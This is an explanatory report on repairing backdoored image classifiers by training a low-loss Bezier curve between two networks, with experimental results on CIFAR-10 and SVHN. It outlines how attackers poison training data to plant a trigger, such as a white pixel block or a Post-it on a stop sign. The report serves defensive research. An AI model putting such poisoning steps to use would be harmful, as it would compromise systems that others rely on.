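# Repairing backdoored neural networks by training a low-loss curve between models

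## What is a backdoored network, and what is a low-loss curve between two networks?

A backdoored neural network behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a hidden pattern, called the trigger. Mode connectivity repair (MCR) is a method for removing such a backdoor from a trained network. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) start with two backdoored networks of the same design. They use a small set of trustworthy examples to train a continuous curve of networks from one to the other, then keep a network from the curve's interior. The method draws on ideas from the security of trained models and the geometry of training.

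### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Attackers usually create a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The method in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is to pick some training images, stamp the trigger on them, change their labels to the ones the attacker wants, and train the network on the altered and unaltered images together in the ordinary way. The share of altered examples is the poisoning rate. The network learns the backdoor during training because a rule linking the trigger to the attacker's label fits the altered examples very well.

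The running example in this report comes from Zhao and colleagues, who used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. They placed a white block in the bottom right corner of 10% of the training images and relabelled them all as class 1. They then trained two networks on the poisoned collection, both using VGG, a common design for image classifiers. Either network will usually classify a photograph of a frog correctly, but will almost always classify it as class 1 if the white block is added.

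The trigger can also be a physical object. Gu and colleagues trained a street-sign detector to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when a yellow square was present, then photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck to it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They also found groups of neurons in the detector's last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. These neurons were already part of the network's architecture and learned to detect the trigger during training.

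### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

A backdoored network's clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images it classifies correctly. Its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images it classifies with the attacker's label. In the CIFAR-10 case, the two backdoored VGG networks had clean accuracies of 85% and 87%, compared with about 88% for an untampered network. Their attack success rates were 99.9% and 98%.

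The attack is hard to notice because the gap in clean accuracy is small. A careful user will test a network on held-out images before relying on it, but those images don't contain the trigger, so the test measures only clean accuracy. When Gu and colleagues backdoored a classifier of handwritten digits, its error on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and in some versions of the attack it was slightly lower.

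A good repair lowers the ASR without reducing clean accuracy. Achieving only one of these is trivial. A network that labels every image "frog" has an ASR of zero but is right only about a tenth of the time, and leaving the network untouched preserves both its accuracy and its backdoor. The ASR counts only predictions of the attacker's label, so if a repaired network classifies a frog image containing the trigger as a deer, the attack counts as a failure even though the prediction is wrong.

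### What the defender has to work with

Training a large network is expensive, so many users download one that somebody else has trained. MCR is designed for a defender who has downloaded such a network. The defender has its weights (the numbers that training set) and a clean set, which is a small collection of correctly labelled examples from a source the attacker could not reach. The defender does not know what the trigger looks like, or whether there is one.

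The original training data are unavailable, which rules out defences that search the training set for poisoned examples and retrain without them. Guessing the trigger is not promising either, because triggers range from squares of pixels to real-world objects and patterns invisible to the eye (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*).

Early evidence on repairing a backdoored network by training it further on clean data was discouraging. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector of American street signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish ones. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, a much larger drop than in a network trained without the backdoor. But the test favored the attacker, because the retraining left the convolutional layers frozen, and these contained the neurons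 that detected the trigger. Later work on fine-tuning, which continues training the whole network on the clean set, found more mixed results.

Zhao and colleagues also assume that the user has two networks of the same design, both of which may have been tampered with. A user with only one network has to create the second, and this step causes much of the method's later trouble.

### Networks as points in a landscape

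Two networks of the same design differ only in their weights. A network's weights are a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. A network with a million weights is then a point in a space of a million dimensions, called weight space. Nearby points are networks with nearly the same weights.

Each point has a height, which is the loss. For a classifier, the loss is usually the cross-entropy averaged over a set of examples. The cross-entropy for an example is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training moves the point toward lower loss.

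The height of the loss landscape depends on the examples as well as the weights. Clean images define one landscape over weight space, and triggered images carrying the attacker's label define another. A backdoored network has low loss in both. Repairing it means finding weights where the loss is still low on the clean images but high on the triggered ones. Peng and colleagues similarly describe backdoor removal as raising the loss on poisoned samples.

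What does the clean landscape look like between two trained networks? The simplest way to find out is to walk in a straight line. Call the two networks w1 and w2, and mix them weight by weight, taking a fraction 1 − λ of the first and λ of the second, with λ running from 0 to 1. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, measure the obstacle on the way by the loss barrier:

barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)·w1 + λ·w2) − ½·[L(w1) + L(w2)]

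The loss barrier between two networks is the highest loss on the straight line between them in weight space, minus the average loss at the line's two ends. A loss basin is a region of weight space in which any two networks have almost no barrier between them.

### The discovery of curved paths

Two networks trained separately, from different random starting weights, usually have a very large barrier between them. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained such pairs on CIFAR-10. For a VGG network, the test error at the middle of the straight line reached 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. For two residual networks, which have shortcut connections between layers, the error peaked at 80% and 66%. Results like these had encouraged the view that every trained network lies at the bottom of its own isolated valley.

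Garipov and colleagues overturned that view in 2018. They held the two trained networks fixed as endpoints and trained a path between them that was allowed to bend. A single bend was enough to keep the training loss and test error nearly constant along the path.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently reached the same result in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, using a method from molecular physics. They connected the endpoints with a chain of intermediate networks and repeatedly adjusted each one to lower its loss, moving it only at right angles to the chain. They added more networks wherever the loss between neighbours was still high. For the deep residual and densely connected networks they tested, the worst test error on the path was on average at most half a percentage point above the endpoints' on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.2 points above on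 CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes. Paths between small, shallow networks still had more noticeable rises in loss. Draxler and colleagues suggested thinking of trained networks as points in a single connected region of low loss.

This finding is called mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a trained network with low loss. The evidence for it is experimental, and there is no general proof for networks of this kind.

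Garipov and colleagues made two observations that bear on repair. First, many low-loss paths connect the same two networks, and training finds one of them. When they trained two bent paths between the same pair of VGG networks, the bends ended up 29.6 units apart, compared with 50 units between the endpoints. Second, the networks along a path differ in what they compute. On CIFAR-100, averaging the predictions of an endpoint and a network 40% of the way along the path cut the error as much as averaging the predictions of the two endpoints. That gain would be impossible if the network on the path repeated the endpoint's mistakes. So a network on the path can match its endpoints in overall accuracy and still treat particular images differently, as a repair requires for triggered images.

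### Why the straight line fails

Part of the explanation is that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. For example, a tiny network with one input, x, and two hidden neurons can compute the absolute value of x. Neuron A multiplies x by 1 and neuron B multiplies it by −1. Each neuron outputs its result if that result is positive and zero otherwise, and the network outputs the sum of the two. A contributes the output when x is positive, and B does when x is negative.

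If A and B swap weights, so that A multiplies by −1 and B by 1, the network still computes the same function, but its weights move from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). Halfway along the straight line between those points, the weights are (0, 0) and the output is zero for every input, even though the networks at both ends are perfect.

This is permutation symmetry: reordering the neurons of a layer, with matching changes in the next layer, changes the weights but not the function. Draxler and colleagues use a similar two-neuron example and show that a spare neuron makes it possible to swap A and B gradually while keeping the output correct. The spare neuron takes over B's role while B's weights change to match A's. B then takes over A's role, so A's weights can change to match B's original ones. This indirect path exists as soon as the network has some spare capacity, which helps explain why large networks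 have low-loss paths that are not straight.

Real networks allow an enormous number of swaps, and Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10^35160 reorderings for VGG-16. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that the random starting weights determine which neuron learns which feature, so training runs with different starts settle on different orderings. Networks that do much the same thing can therefore have quite different weights.

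Mismatched neuron ordering accounts for some of the barrier between two networks, but at ordinary widths much of it remains after one network's neurons are reordered to match the other's. Ainsworth and colleagues did bring the barrier to zero by reordering for a pair of residual networks on CIFAR-10. But Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, point out that such results have depended on very wide networks, 32 times the normal width for one common residual design. They also found that at such widths simple averaging works tolerably well without reordering, losing about 2.7 percentage points of accuracy for that design. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, *REPAIR* (2022) reports a barrier of 76% between two residual networks even after alignment, which a further correction to the neurons' activations reduced to 20%. Peng and colleagues base a repair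 method, discussed later, on the reordering symmetry.

Curved paths need no such alignment, and researchers are still finding them in new kinds of network. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, connected pairs of separately trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and pairs of small models that match pictures with captions. This took more work than connecting the classifiers of 2018. Moving all the layers towards the other endpoint at once failed, so they moved the layers in an order suited to each design and retrained after every step to bring the loss back down. Low-loss paths seem to exist between many kinds of trained network, though the method for finding one depends on the design.

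MCR trains a low-loss path between two backdoored networks using only the clean set, so clean examples determine which of the many possible low-loss paths it follows. This training does nothing to preserve the backdoor, so a network on the path that is far enough from both endpoints may lose it while still classifying ordinary images well.

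## How is the repair curve built and trained?

The defender begins with two networks, w1 and w2, and leaves both unchanged. The shape of the curve between them depends on a third set of weights, the control point, written θ (theta). Training the curve means adjusting θ until the networks along the curve have low loss on the clean set. *Visualizing Mode Connectivity*, by Izmailov, Garipov and Wilson, explains that θ has the same size and structure as w1 and w2, so a network with a million weights has a control point with a million numbers.

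### The formula for the curve

A number t between 0 and 1 gives a position on the curve, and each position is a complete network. Zhao and colleagues used a quadratic Bezier curve, a smooth curve of the kind found in drawing software:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²·w1 + 2t(1 − t)·θ + t²·w2

Here φ(t) is the full list of the network's weights at position t. The three multipliers are numbers that always add up to 1. Each weight in φ(t) is the sum of the corresponding weights in w1, θ and w2, after each is multiplied by its multiplier. The result is w1 at t = 0 and w2 at t = 1.

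The other common choice is a polygonal chain with one bend, which runs straight from w1 to θ and then straight from θ to w2:

φ(t) = 2(0.5 − t)·w1 + 2t·θ, for t from 0 to 0.5

φ(t) = 2(1 − t)·θ + 2(t − 0.5)·w2, for t from 0.5 to 1

The table gives the share of each ingredient at several positions.

| t | Bezier: w1 | Bezier: θ | Bezier: w2 | Chain: w1 | Chain: θ | Chain: w2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
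| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 56.25% | 37.5% | 6.25% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 6.25% | 37.5% | 56.25% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 18% | 81% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain passes through θ at its midpoint, so θ must itself be a good network. The Bezier curve bends towards θ but generally doesn't pass through it, and θ never makes up more than half of the mixture. θ can therefore be a poor network even when the networks along the curve are good.

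Garipov and colleagues trained both kinds of curve and usually found that they performed similarly. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the worst test error was 7.01% on the Bezier curve and 7.28% on the chain. The Bezier curve was 1.55 times as long as the straight line between the endpoints, and the chain was 1.83 times as long. The exception was a wide residual network, whose worst error was 4.83% on the Bezier curve but 10.38% on the chain.

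Either way, every network on the curve is a mixture of w1, w2 and θ, so the whole curve lies in the plane through those three points. The defender therefore chooses only from a two-dimensional slice of a weight space that may have millions of dimensions. Training moves θ, which rotates the plane around the line joining w1 and w2 until the plane contains a low-loss path between them.

### The training objective

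Training minimises the average clean loss over all positions:

L(θ) = E[ℓ(φ(t))], with t uniform between 0 and 1

Here ℓ is the loss of a single network on the clean set, and E is the average over random values of t. Zhao and colleagues use cross-entropy for ℓ.

An average per unit of length would seem more natural, because equal steps in t cover unequal distances along a Bezier curve. To get it, one would weight each position by the curve's speed there, ‖φ′(t)‖, which is the distance covered per unit of t:

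length average = ∫ ℓ(φ(t))·‖φ′(t)‖ dt ÷ ∫ ‖φ′(t)‖ dt

The speed depends on θ, so changing θ also changes the weighting of the positions and the total length in the denominator. A correct gradient has to account for both changes, and the loss at one random position isn't enough to do that. Garipov and colleagues call this gradient intractable for Bezier curves.

When t is drawn uniformly, the distribution of positions does not depend on θ. The gradient at one random position is therefore correct on average, like the gradient on one random batch of images in ordinary training. Garipov and colleagues also measured both averages on their finished curves and found them nearly equal. Among their image classifiers, the averages differed most for the Bezier curve between two wide residual networks, where they were 0.033 and 0.038.

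Training the curve on loss rather than accuracy matters for repair because a path can preserve accuracy without removing the backdoor. Garipov and colleagues describe such a path. In a network without batch normalisation (explained below) whose neurons output zero for negative inputs, shrinking the weights towards zero in the right proportions scales down all the output scores but doesn't change which is largest. A path can therefore shrink w1 almost to nothing and then grow w2 from there, and every network on it except the all-zero one will label every image, including the triggered ones, exactly as one of the endpoints does. The backdoor would survive along the whole path. However, the loss rises substantially on this path because the shrunken networks spread their probabilities almost evenly over the classes, so training on the cross-entropy doesn't favour it.

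### The training loop

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Set θ to the average of the endpoints, ½(w1 + w2).
2. Take a batch of images from the clean set and draw t at random between 0 and 1.
3. Mix w1, θ and w2 in the proportions for that t to form the network φ(t).
4. Run the batch through this network and compute the cross-entropy.
5. Compute the gradient with respect to θ and use it to update θ alone.
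6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the chosen number of epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the clean set.
7. Pick a position t, form the network there, recompute its batch-normalisation statistics and keep it.

The choice of t in the last step involves a trade-off between clean accuracy and removing the backdoor, which a later section covers.

Step 1 makes the initial curve a straight line. Peng and colleagues show this by rewriting the Bezier formula in terms of the deviation d, the difference between θ and the average of the endpoints:

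φ(t) = (1 − t)·w1 + t·w2 + 2t(1 − t)·d

The first two terms give the straight line, and the third bends it. At the start d is zero, so the first batches go through networks on the straight line, and those near the middle usually sit on the loss barrier. The gradients there push θ, and the curve with it, off the barrier. Izmailov and colleagues' video of this process for a pair of small residual networks shows a tunnel of low loss forming between two isolated low-loss regions.

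### Why the middle of the curve learns most

The gradient in step 5 has a simple form. At a given t, the network is φ(t) = (a fixed part) + 2t(1 − t)·θ, where the fixed part comes from w1 and w2. If one number in θ increases by a small amount, the corresponding weight of the network increases by 2t(1 − t) times that amount, and no other weight changes. By the chain rule,

gradient with respect to θ = 2t(1 − t) × gradient with respect to the network's weights

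The software therefore runs ordinary backpropagation on the mixed network and multiplies the gradient by a factor that depends on t. This factor is 0.5 at the midpoint, 0.18 at t = 0.1, about 0.02 at t = 0.01 and zero at the endpoints.

The same factor also limits how far a change in θ moves the network. If the defender uses plain gradient descent and draws position t, the step changes θ by the learning rate times 2t(1 − t) times the network's gradient, and the network at t moves by 2t(1 − t) times that change. The network therefore moves (2t(1 − t))² times as far as it would in fine-tuning at the same learning rate, which is a quarter as far at the midpoint and about 3% as far at t = 0.1.

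Networks very close to an endpoint stay almost identical to it regardless of training, so a backdoor in the endpoint network is still present a tiny distance along the curve. Draws from the middle of the curve largely determine θ, and the networks nearer the ends change as θ changes. The change in the network at t = 0.1 therefore comes mostly from gradients computed at other positions.

The method differs from fine-tuning because t changes with every batch, so the same θ has to work at every position on the curve. If the defender trained only at t = 0.5, w1 and w2 would contribute a constant, and each update would move the midpoint network down its own clean loss. That would be fine-tuning with smaller steps, starting from the average of the two endpoints.

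A single control point also can't bend the first part of the curve without bending the last part. *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) uses a cubic Bezier curve, whose two control points allow separate control near each endpoint. At t = 0.1, the nearer control point makes up 24.3% of the network and the farther one 2.7%. The paper develops this method for connecting networks in general. In backdoor repair, the extra freedom could help if one endpoint is harder to leave than the other, but it requires training a second full set of weights on the same small clean set.

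### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has only two weights, x and y, and its clean loss is (x² + y² − 1)². The loss is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin and positive everywhere else. The curve's endpoints, w1 = (1, 0) and w2 = (0, 1), both lie on this circle.

Training starts with θ at the average of the two endpoints, (0.5, 0.5), so the curve is initially the straight line between them. This line passes inside the circle. At its midpoint, x² + y² is 0.5 and the loss is (−0.5)² = 0.25.

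Suppose the first draw is t = 0.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights is 4(x² + y² − 1)·(x, y), which is (−1, −1) at this point. Multiplying by 0.5 gives a gradient of (−0.5, −0.5) for θ. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ moves to (0.55, 0.55). This moves the midpoint network from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.525, 0.525) and reduces its loss from 0.25 to about 0.20. If the first draw had been t = 0.1, the gradient for θ would have been only about (−0.12, −0.01).

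Further steps push θ outwards and the curve bulges towards the circle. When θ is near (0.914, 0.914), the midpoint lies almost exactly on the circle:

0.25·(1, 0) + 0.5·(0.914, 0.914) + 0.25·(0, 1) = (0.707, 0.707)

The rest of the curve has followed.

| t | Network with θ = (0.5, 0.5) | Clean loss | Network with θ = (0.914, 0.914) | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
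| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.032 | (0.975, 0.175) | 0.0004 |
| 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.141 | (0.905, 0.405) | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | (0.707, 0.707) | about 0 |

The average loss over the curve falls from 0.133 to about 0.0002. Training would move θ slightly further, to about (0.923, 0.923), because it minimises this average rather than the loss at the midpoint. Every network on the curve has a loss near zero, but the control point itself lies well outside the circle. At (0.914, 0.914), its loss is 0.45, higher than anywhere on the original straight line.

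The choice between the two averages also matters little in this example. With θ at (0.914, 0.914), the curve's speed with respect to t is 1.84 at its ends and 1.41 in the middle, so drawing t uniformly gives the ends slightly less weight than averaging by length would.

### Correcting the batch-normalisation statistics

Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the output of each neuron to a standard range. If x is the output, μ its mean and σ its standard deviation, the layer computes

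γ·(x − μ) ÷ (σ + ε) + β

where γ and β are trained weights and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training the layer computes μ and σ from the current batch. In use, when there might be only a single image to classify, it relies on running averages saved during training.

The values of μ and σ depend on all the weights in the earlier layers, so they are right for one network only. Curve training forms a different network for each batch and doesn't collect running averages for any of them. After picking a position on the curve, the defender must therefore run the clean set through the chosen network to collect its μ and σ. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) describes doing this by running one epoch of training with all trainable weights frozen, so that only the statistics change.

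Using an endpoint's statistics can ruin the curve network. Suppose a neuron's output has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 in w1, but a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the curve network. With the correct statistics, and with γ = 1 and β = 0, the rescaled outputs centre on zero and about half of them are positive. With the endpoint's statistics, they centre on −3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so practically all are negative. If the next step sets negative values to zero, the neuron outputs zero for practically every image. Similar errors in other neurons accumulate from layer to layer.

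Averaging the statistics of w1 and w2 doesn't solve the problem. If a neuron responds to unrelated features in the two networks, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, then the average of the two signals has a standard deviation of about 0.71. The averaged standard deviation would still be 1, so the layer's output would be too small.

This mistake can also mislead a defender. A network with the wrong statistics may have a low ASR simply because it is broken. Low clean accuracy would reveal the failure, but the defender might blame the curve and discard a good position on it. The images used to correct the statistics should come from the clean set, since triggered images would shift the statistics towards the attacker's data.

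### Computing cost

A defender has to store w1, w2 and θ, plus the mixed network formed at each step. For a network of 15 million weights at four bytes each, these four lists take 240 megabytes, compared with 60 for a single network. Only one network processes images at a time, so its intermediate results take no more memory than in ordinary training.

Each step of curve training adds a weighted sum of three lists and one multiplication of the gradient. This extra computation grows in proportion to the number of weights and doesn't depend on the batch size. Garipov and colleagues found that an epoch of curve training usually took less than 50% longer than an epoch of ordinary training for the same network.

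Training the curve takes a modest amount of compute because the clean set is small. With 2,500 clean images, 100 epochs put 250,000 images through the network, equal to five passes over the CIFAR-10 training set. Garipov and colleagues trained each of their VGG-16 networks for 200 such passes. A very small clean set takes even less compute, but training then samples few values of t. If a batch holds 128 images, a clean set of 50 images gives one step per epoch, so 100 epochs sample only 100 positions on the curve.

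Checking many positions on the curve can take more computation than the training itself, because each one needs its own pass over the training data for batch normalisation before it is tested. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* reports that evaluating a whole curve takes more computation than an epoch of training. Garipov and colleagues needed 50 additional passes to combine the predictions of 50 networks from one curve.

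### Settings and software

Zhao and colleagues trained a quadratic Bezier curve for 100 epochs. Their VGG network had 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers, and their residual network had 26 layers. They took the clean set from the original test images and measured the results on 5,000 other test images. In 2025 Peng and colleagues trained the curves in their own method for 200 epochs on 5% of the clean training data.

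One public implementation is BackdoorBench's *defense.mcr*, part of a code base for comparing backdoor attacks and defences. Its main options are:

| Option | What it controls |
|---|---|
| `curve` | the type of curve |
| `num_bends` | the number of bends |
| `train_curve_epochs` | how many epochs to train the curve |
| `test_t` | the position of the network to test |
| `test_curve_every` | how often to test networks along the curve |
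| `ratio` | the share of clean data to use |
| `ft_epochs` | how many epochs of fine-tuning to use for the second endpoint |
| `load_other_model_path` | a file with a different second endpoint |
| `use_clean_subset` | whether the clean subset or the poisoned data supplies the images for curve training and batch normalisation |

BackdoorBench's default setup is for a defender with only one model, and it fine-tunes a copy of that model to make the second endpoint. To reproduce the original two-model setting, a user must supply the second model through `load_other_model_path`.

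The `use_clean_subset` option matters most for the repair. If the curve is trained on the poisoned data, the objective includes triggered images with the attacker's label, so θ is trained to preserve the backdoor too.

Researchers count a curve's bends differently. Garipov and colleagues count only the trainable points, so a quadratic Bezier curve has one bend. Peng and colleagues say the same curve has three, evidently including the two endpoints. Anyone reproducing a result needs to know which count the code uses, because three trainable points would give a more flexible curve with three times as many weights to train.

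## How well did it work in the first experiments, and how much clean data did it need?

Zhao and colleagues trained repair curves between four pairs of backdoored networks. The pairs covered every combination of two designs (VGG and a 26-layer residual network) and two image collections (CIFAR-10 and SVHN). In SVHN, the network has to name a digit in a photograph of a house number. With 2,500 clean images, each of the four curves contained a network with an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 2.5% and a clean accuracy within four percentage points of an untampered network's. With 50 clean images, the results were much more uneven.

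### The attacks and the test images

As in the running example, the two networks in each pair learned from the same training data, with the white block on 10% of the images. Relabelling all of these images as class 1 is the single-target attack. In the all-targets attack the label depended on the original class: Zhao and colleagues added 1 to the class number and took the result modulo 9, so most classes moved up by one. (If the ten classes run from 0 to 9, this formula sends both 0 and 9 to class 1 and never produces a 9.)

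The table shows how the endpoints of two of the pairs behaved before the repair.

| Attack | Data and network | Clean accuracy of w1 and w2 | ASR of w1 and w2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-target | CIFAR-10, VGG | 85% and 87% | 99.9% and 98% |
| Single-target | SVHN, residual | 94.6% and 92.3% | 99.8% and 99.8% |
| All-targets | CIFAR-10, VGG | 85.8% and 81% | 87.1% and 86.4% |
| All-targets | SVHN, residual | 93.9% and 92.5% | 91.7% and 90.8% |

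The all-targets attack succeeds less often because it is harder to learn. To give a frog image with the trigger the label after "frog", the network has to recognise the frog first, so its ordinary mistakes also make the attack fail. Consistent with this, the first CIFAR-10 network misclassified 14.2% of clean images, and the attack failed on 12.9% of triggered ones.

The clean sets came from the original test images, so the defender had exactly the same kind of images as those later used to measure the repair, and the endpoints had never trained on them. A defender who collects new examples will usually have a slightly worse match. But all the competing methods received the same images, so the close match doesn't favour the curve over them.

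An ASR of zero is not the right standard for a successful repair. A network with no backdoor still mistakes some triggered frogs for class 1, just as it mistakes some ordinary frogs for class 1. If its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, one ninth of them land on the attacker's label. An untampered VGG network with a 12% error rate on CIFAR-10 would then have an ASR of about 1.3%. (This assumes that the triggered test images exclude those that really belong to class 1. They evidently do, since some of the reported ASRs are as low as 0.3%.)

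### What scarce data costs when there is no backdoor

Before repairing any networks, Zhao and colleagues tested how well a curve trained on a small clean set could connect two untampered VGG networks on CIFAR-10. Networks along the curve lost at most 5 percentage points of test accuracy compared with the endpoints when the clean set had 2,500 images, and at most 10 when it had 1,000. The worst network was usually near the middle of the curve (t = 0.5), whatever the size of the clean set.

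Loss stayed almost constant along the paths that Garipov and colleagues found in 2018, but they trained those paths on the full training set. Zhao and colleagues had at most a twentieth as many images. Even between untampered networks, with no backdoor to remove, a curve trained on so few images loses accuracy between its endpoints. Measuring that loss helps separate it from any loss caused by removing a backdoor.

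### Results for the four pairs

For each pair, Zhao and colleagues picked one point on the curve and reported results for the network at that point with five sizes of clean set. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then ASR, for the single-target attack.

| Clean images | CIFAR-10, VGG (t = 0.1) | CIFAR-10, residual (t = 0.2) | SVHN, VGG (t = 0.7) | SVHN, residual (t = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
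| 2,500 | 88% / 1.1% | 87% / 0.6% | 95% / 2% | 96% / 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 83% / 0.8% | 83% / 1.2% | 93% / 6% | 94% / 3% |
| 500 | 80% / 1.5% | 80% / 1.3% | 91% / 2% | 93% / 3.6% |
| 250 | 77% / 3.3% | 77% / 2.3% | 87% / 9% | 89% / 4.3% |
| 50 | 63% / 2.5% | 67% / 5.3% | 75% / 22% | 82% / 16% |

In two of the cases with 2,500 images, the repaired network was more accurate on clean data than either endpoint. The repaired VGG network on CIFAR-10 scored 88%, against 85% and 87% for its endpoints, and the residual network on SVHN scored 96%, against 94.6% and 92.3%. The endpoints had not been trained on these clean images, so training on them could improve ordinary classification as well as remove the backdoor.

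On CIFAR-10, the repaired networks had about the same attack success rate (ASR) as a network with no backdoor would have. For example, the VGG network repaired with 50 clean images misclassified 37% of clean test images. If triggered images were misclassified at the same rate and the errors were spread evenly across the nine wrong classes, 4.1% of triggered images would be classified as class 1, the attack's target. The measured ASR was 2.5%.

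The SVHN results are less clear. Every ASR there is above the even share. For the residual network with 2,500 images, for example, the even share is about 0.4% and the measured ASR is 2.5%. But networks that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch on the same clean images, and so had no backdoor, also had ASRs about twice their even share. Errors on SVHN seem to lean towards class 1. The repaired networks may have kept a trace of the backdoor, but it was small with 500 or more images.

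The ASR doesn't count wrong answers other than the attacker's label, so Zhao and colleagues also compared the predictions for triggered images with the true labels. The error rate on triggered images followed the same trend as the error rate on clean images away from the ends of the curve. The repaired networks mostly gave triggered images their true labels, such as "frog" for a frog with a white block.

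Results along the whole curve for the all-targets attack on CIFAR-10 led to the same conclusion as for the single-target attack. The attack success rate was low from roughly t = 0.1 to t = 0.9, and the size of the clean set mainly affected clean accuracy.

### How much clean data is enough?

Reducing the clean set from 2,500 images to 250 lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the pair. Reducing it further to 50 lowered accuracy by another 7 to 14 points. Over the same range, the ASR on CIFAR-10 never rose above 5.3%. On CIFAR-10, then, a defender with too little data still removes most of the backdoor but ends up with a less accurate network, which they can detect by testing it on clean images.

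The two SVHN pairs are exceptions at 50 images. The ASR reached 22% for the VGG network and 16% for the residual network, far above what ordinary errors would explain. The VGG network was already at 9% with 250 images. Clean accuracy would not have warned a defender, because the residual network still had 82%, compared with 63% for the fully repaired VGG network on CIFAR-10. The SVHN backdoors also survived fine-tuning, which left ASRs of about 60% with 50 images.

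Clean accuracy probably drops partly because the control point overfits the 50 images and partly because there are few training steps.

With 250 clean images, or 25 per class if the sample is balanced, the ASR stayed below 10% in all four pairs, and clean accuracy was between 77% and 89%. With 2,500 images, equal in number to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, clean accuracy fell little or not at all.

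Fifty images are also too few for choosing a position on the curve. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating clean accuracy by cross-validation, where the defender repeatedly trains a curve on most of the clean set and tests it on the rest. With 50 images split into five groups, each test uses ten images, so one mistake changes its result by 10 percentage points. They found that the results for 50 images deviated strongly from those for other sizes and advised using a larger set. However, the patent application for the method, *Mitigating Adversarial Effects in Machine Learning Systems* (Chen, Das and colleagues, 2021), gives 50, 100 and 250 as examples of how many clean images a defender might have.

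### How stable are the numbers?

The figures in the table come from single curves, so small differences between them mean little. An accuracy of 88% measured on 5,000 test images has a standard error of about half a percentage point from the random selection of images alone, and training adds further variation.

Zhao and colleagues measured that variation for one of the four pairs, the residual networks on CIFAR-10. For each size of clean set they trained ten curves from random starting points, with the learning rate picked at random from 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the ten curves at t = 0.2.

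| Clean images | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 87 ± 0.21% | 1.2 ± 0.47% |
| 1,000 | 83 ± 0.2% | 1.6 ± 0.54% |
| 500 | 80.4 ± 0.72% | 1.3 ± 0.64% |
| 250 | 78.4 ± 0.82% | 1.9 ± 1% |
| 50 | 69 ± 1.9% | 2.6 ± 0.54% |

The low ASR on CIFAR-10 is therefore not due to chance, at least for this pair. The test was narrow, though, because it varied how the curve was trained but not the attack or the network design. The ASR may also vary more than it did across these ten curves, because the single curve in the earlier table had an ASR of 5.3% with 50 images, five standard deviations above the mean of the ten.

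No such test exists for the SVHN pairs, where it would have been more informative. The ASR of the VGG network on SVHN went from 2% to 6%, back to 2% and then to 9% as the clean set shrank. That looks like substantial variation between runs, so the 22% and 16% at 50 images might also have been quite different in another run.

The amount of data matters more in the middle of the curve. At t = 0.4, the mean clean accuracy over the ten runs was 80.5% with 2,500 images and 40.5% with 50. This is a drop of 40 points, compared with 18 at t = 0.2. The ASR was about the same at both positions, so a defender with little data has a strong reason to stay near an endpoint.

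### Was the curve consistently better than fine-tuning?

Zhao and colleagues wrote that their method "consistently maintains superior accuracy on clean data" while keeping the ASR low. They compared it with four alternatives: fine-tuning, pruning followed by fine-tuning, training a new network from scratch, and adding random noise to the weights. Fine-tuning was the strongest of the four. These are fine-tuning's results after 100 epochs on the same clean sets, again with clean accuracy first and ASR second.

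| Clean images | CIFAR-10, VGG | CIFAR-10, residual | SVHN, VGG | SVHN, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 84% / 1.5% | 85% / 0.7% | 93% / 11% | 96% / 14% |
| 1,000 | 82% / 0.9% | 84% / 8.7% | 92% / 10% | 94% / 7% |
| 500 | 78% / 0.5% | 83% / 19% | 90% / 13% | 91% / 29% |
| 250 | 74% / 1.9% | 83% / 20% | 89% / 30% | 89% / 63% |
| 50 | 46% / 2.8% | 72% / 18% | 77% / 61% | 76% / 60% |

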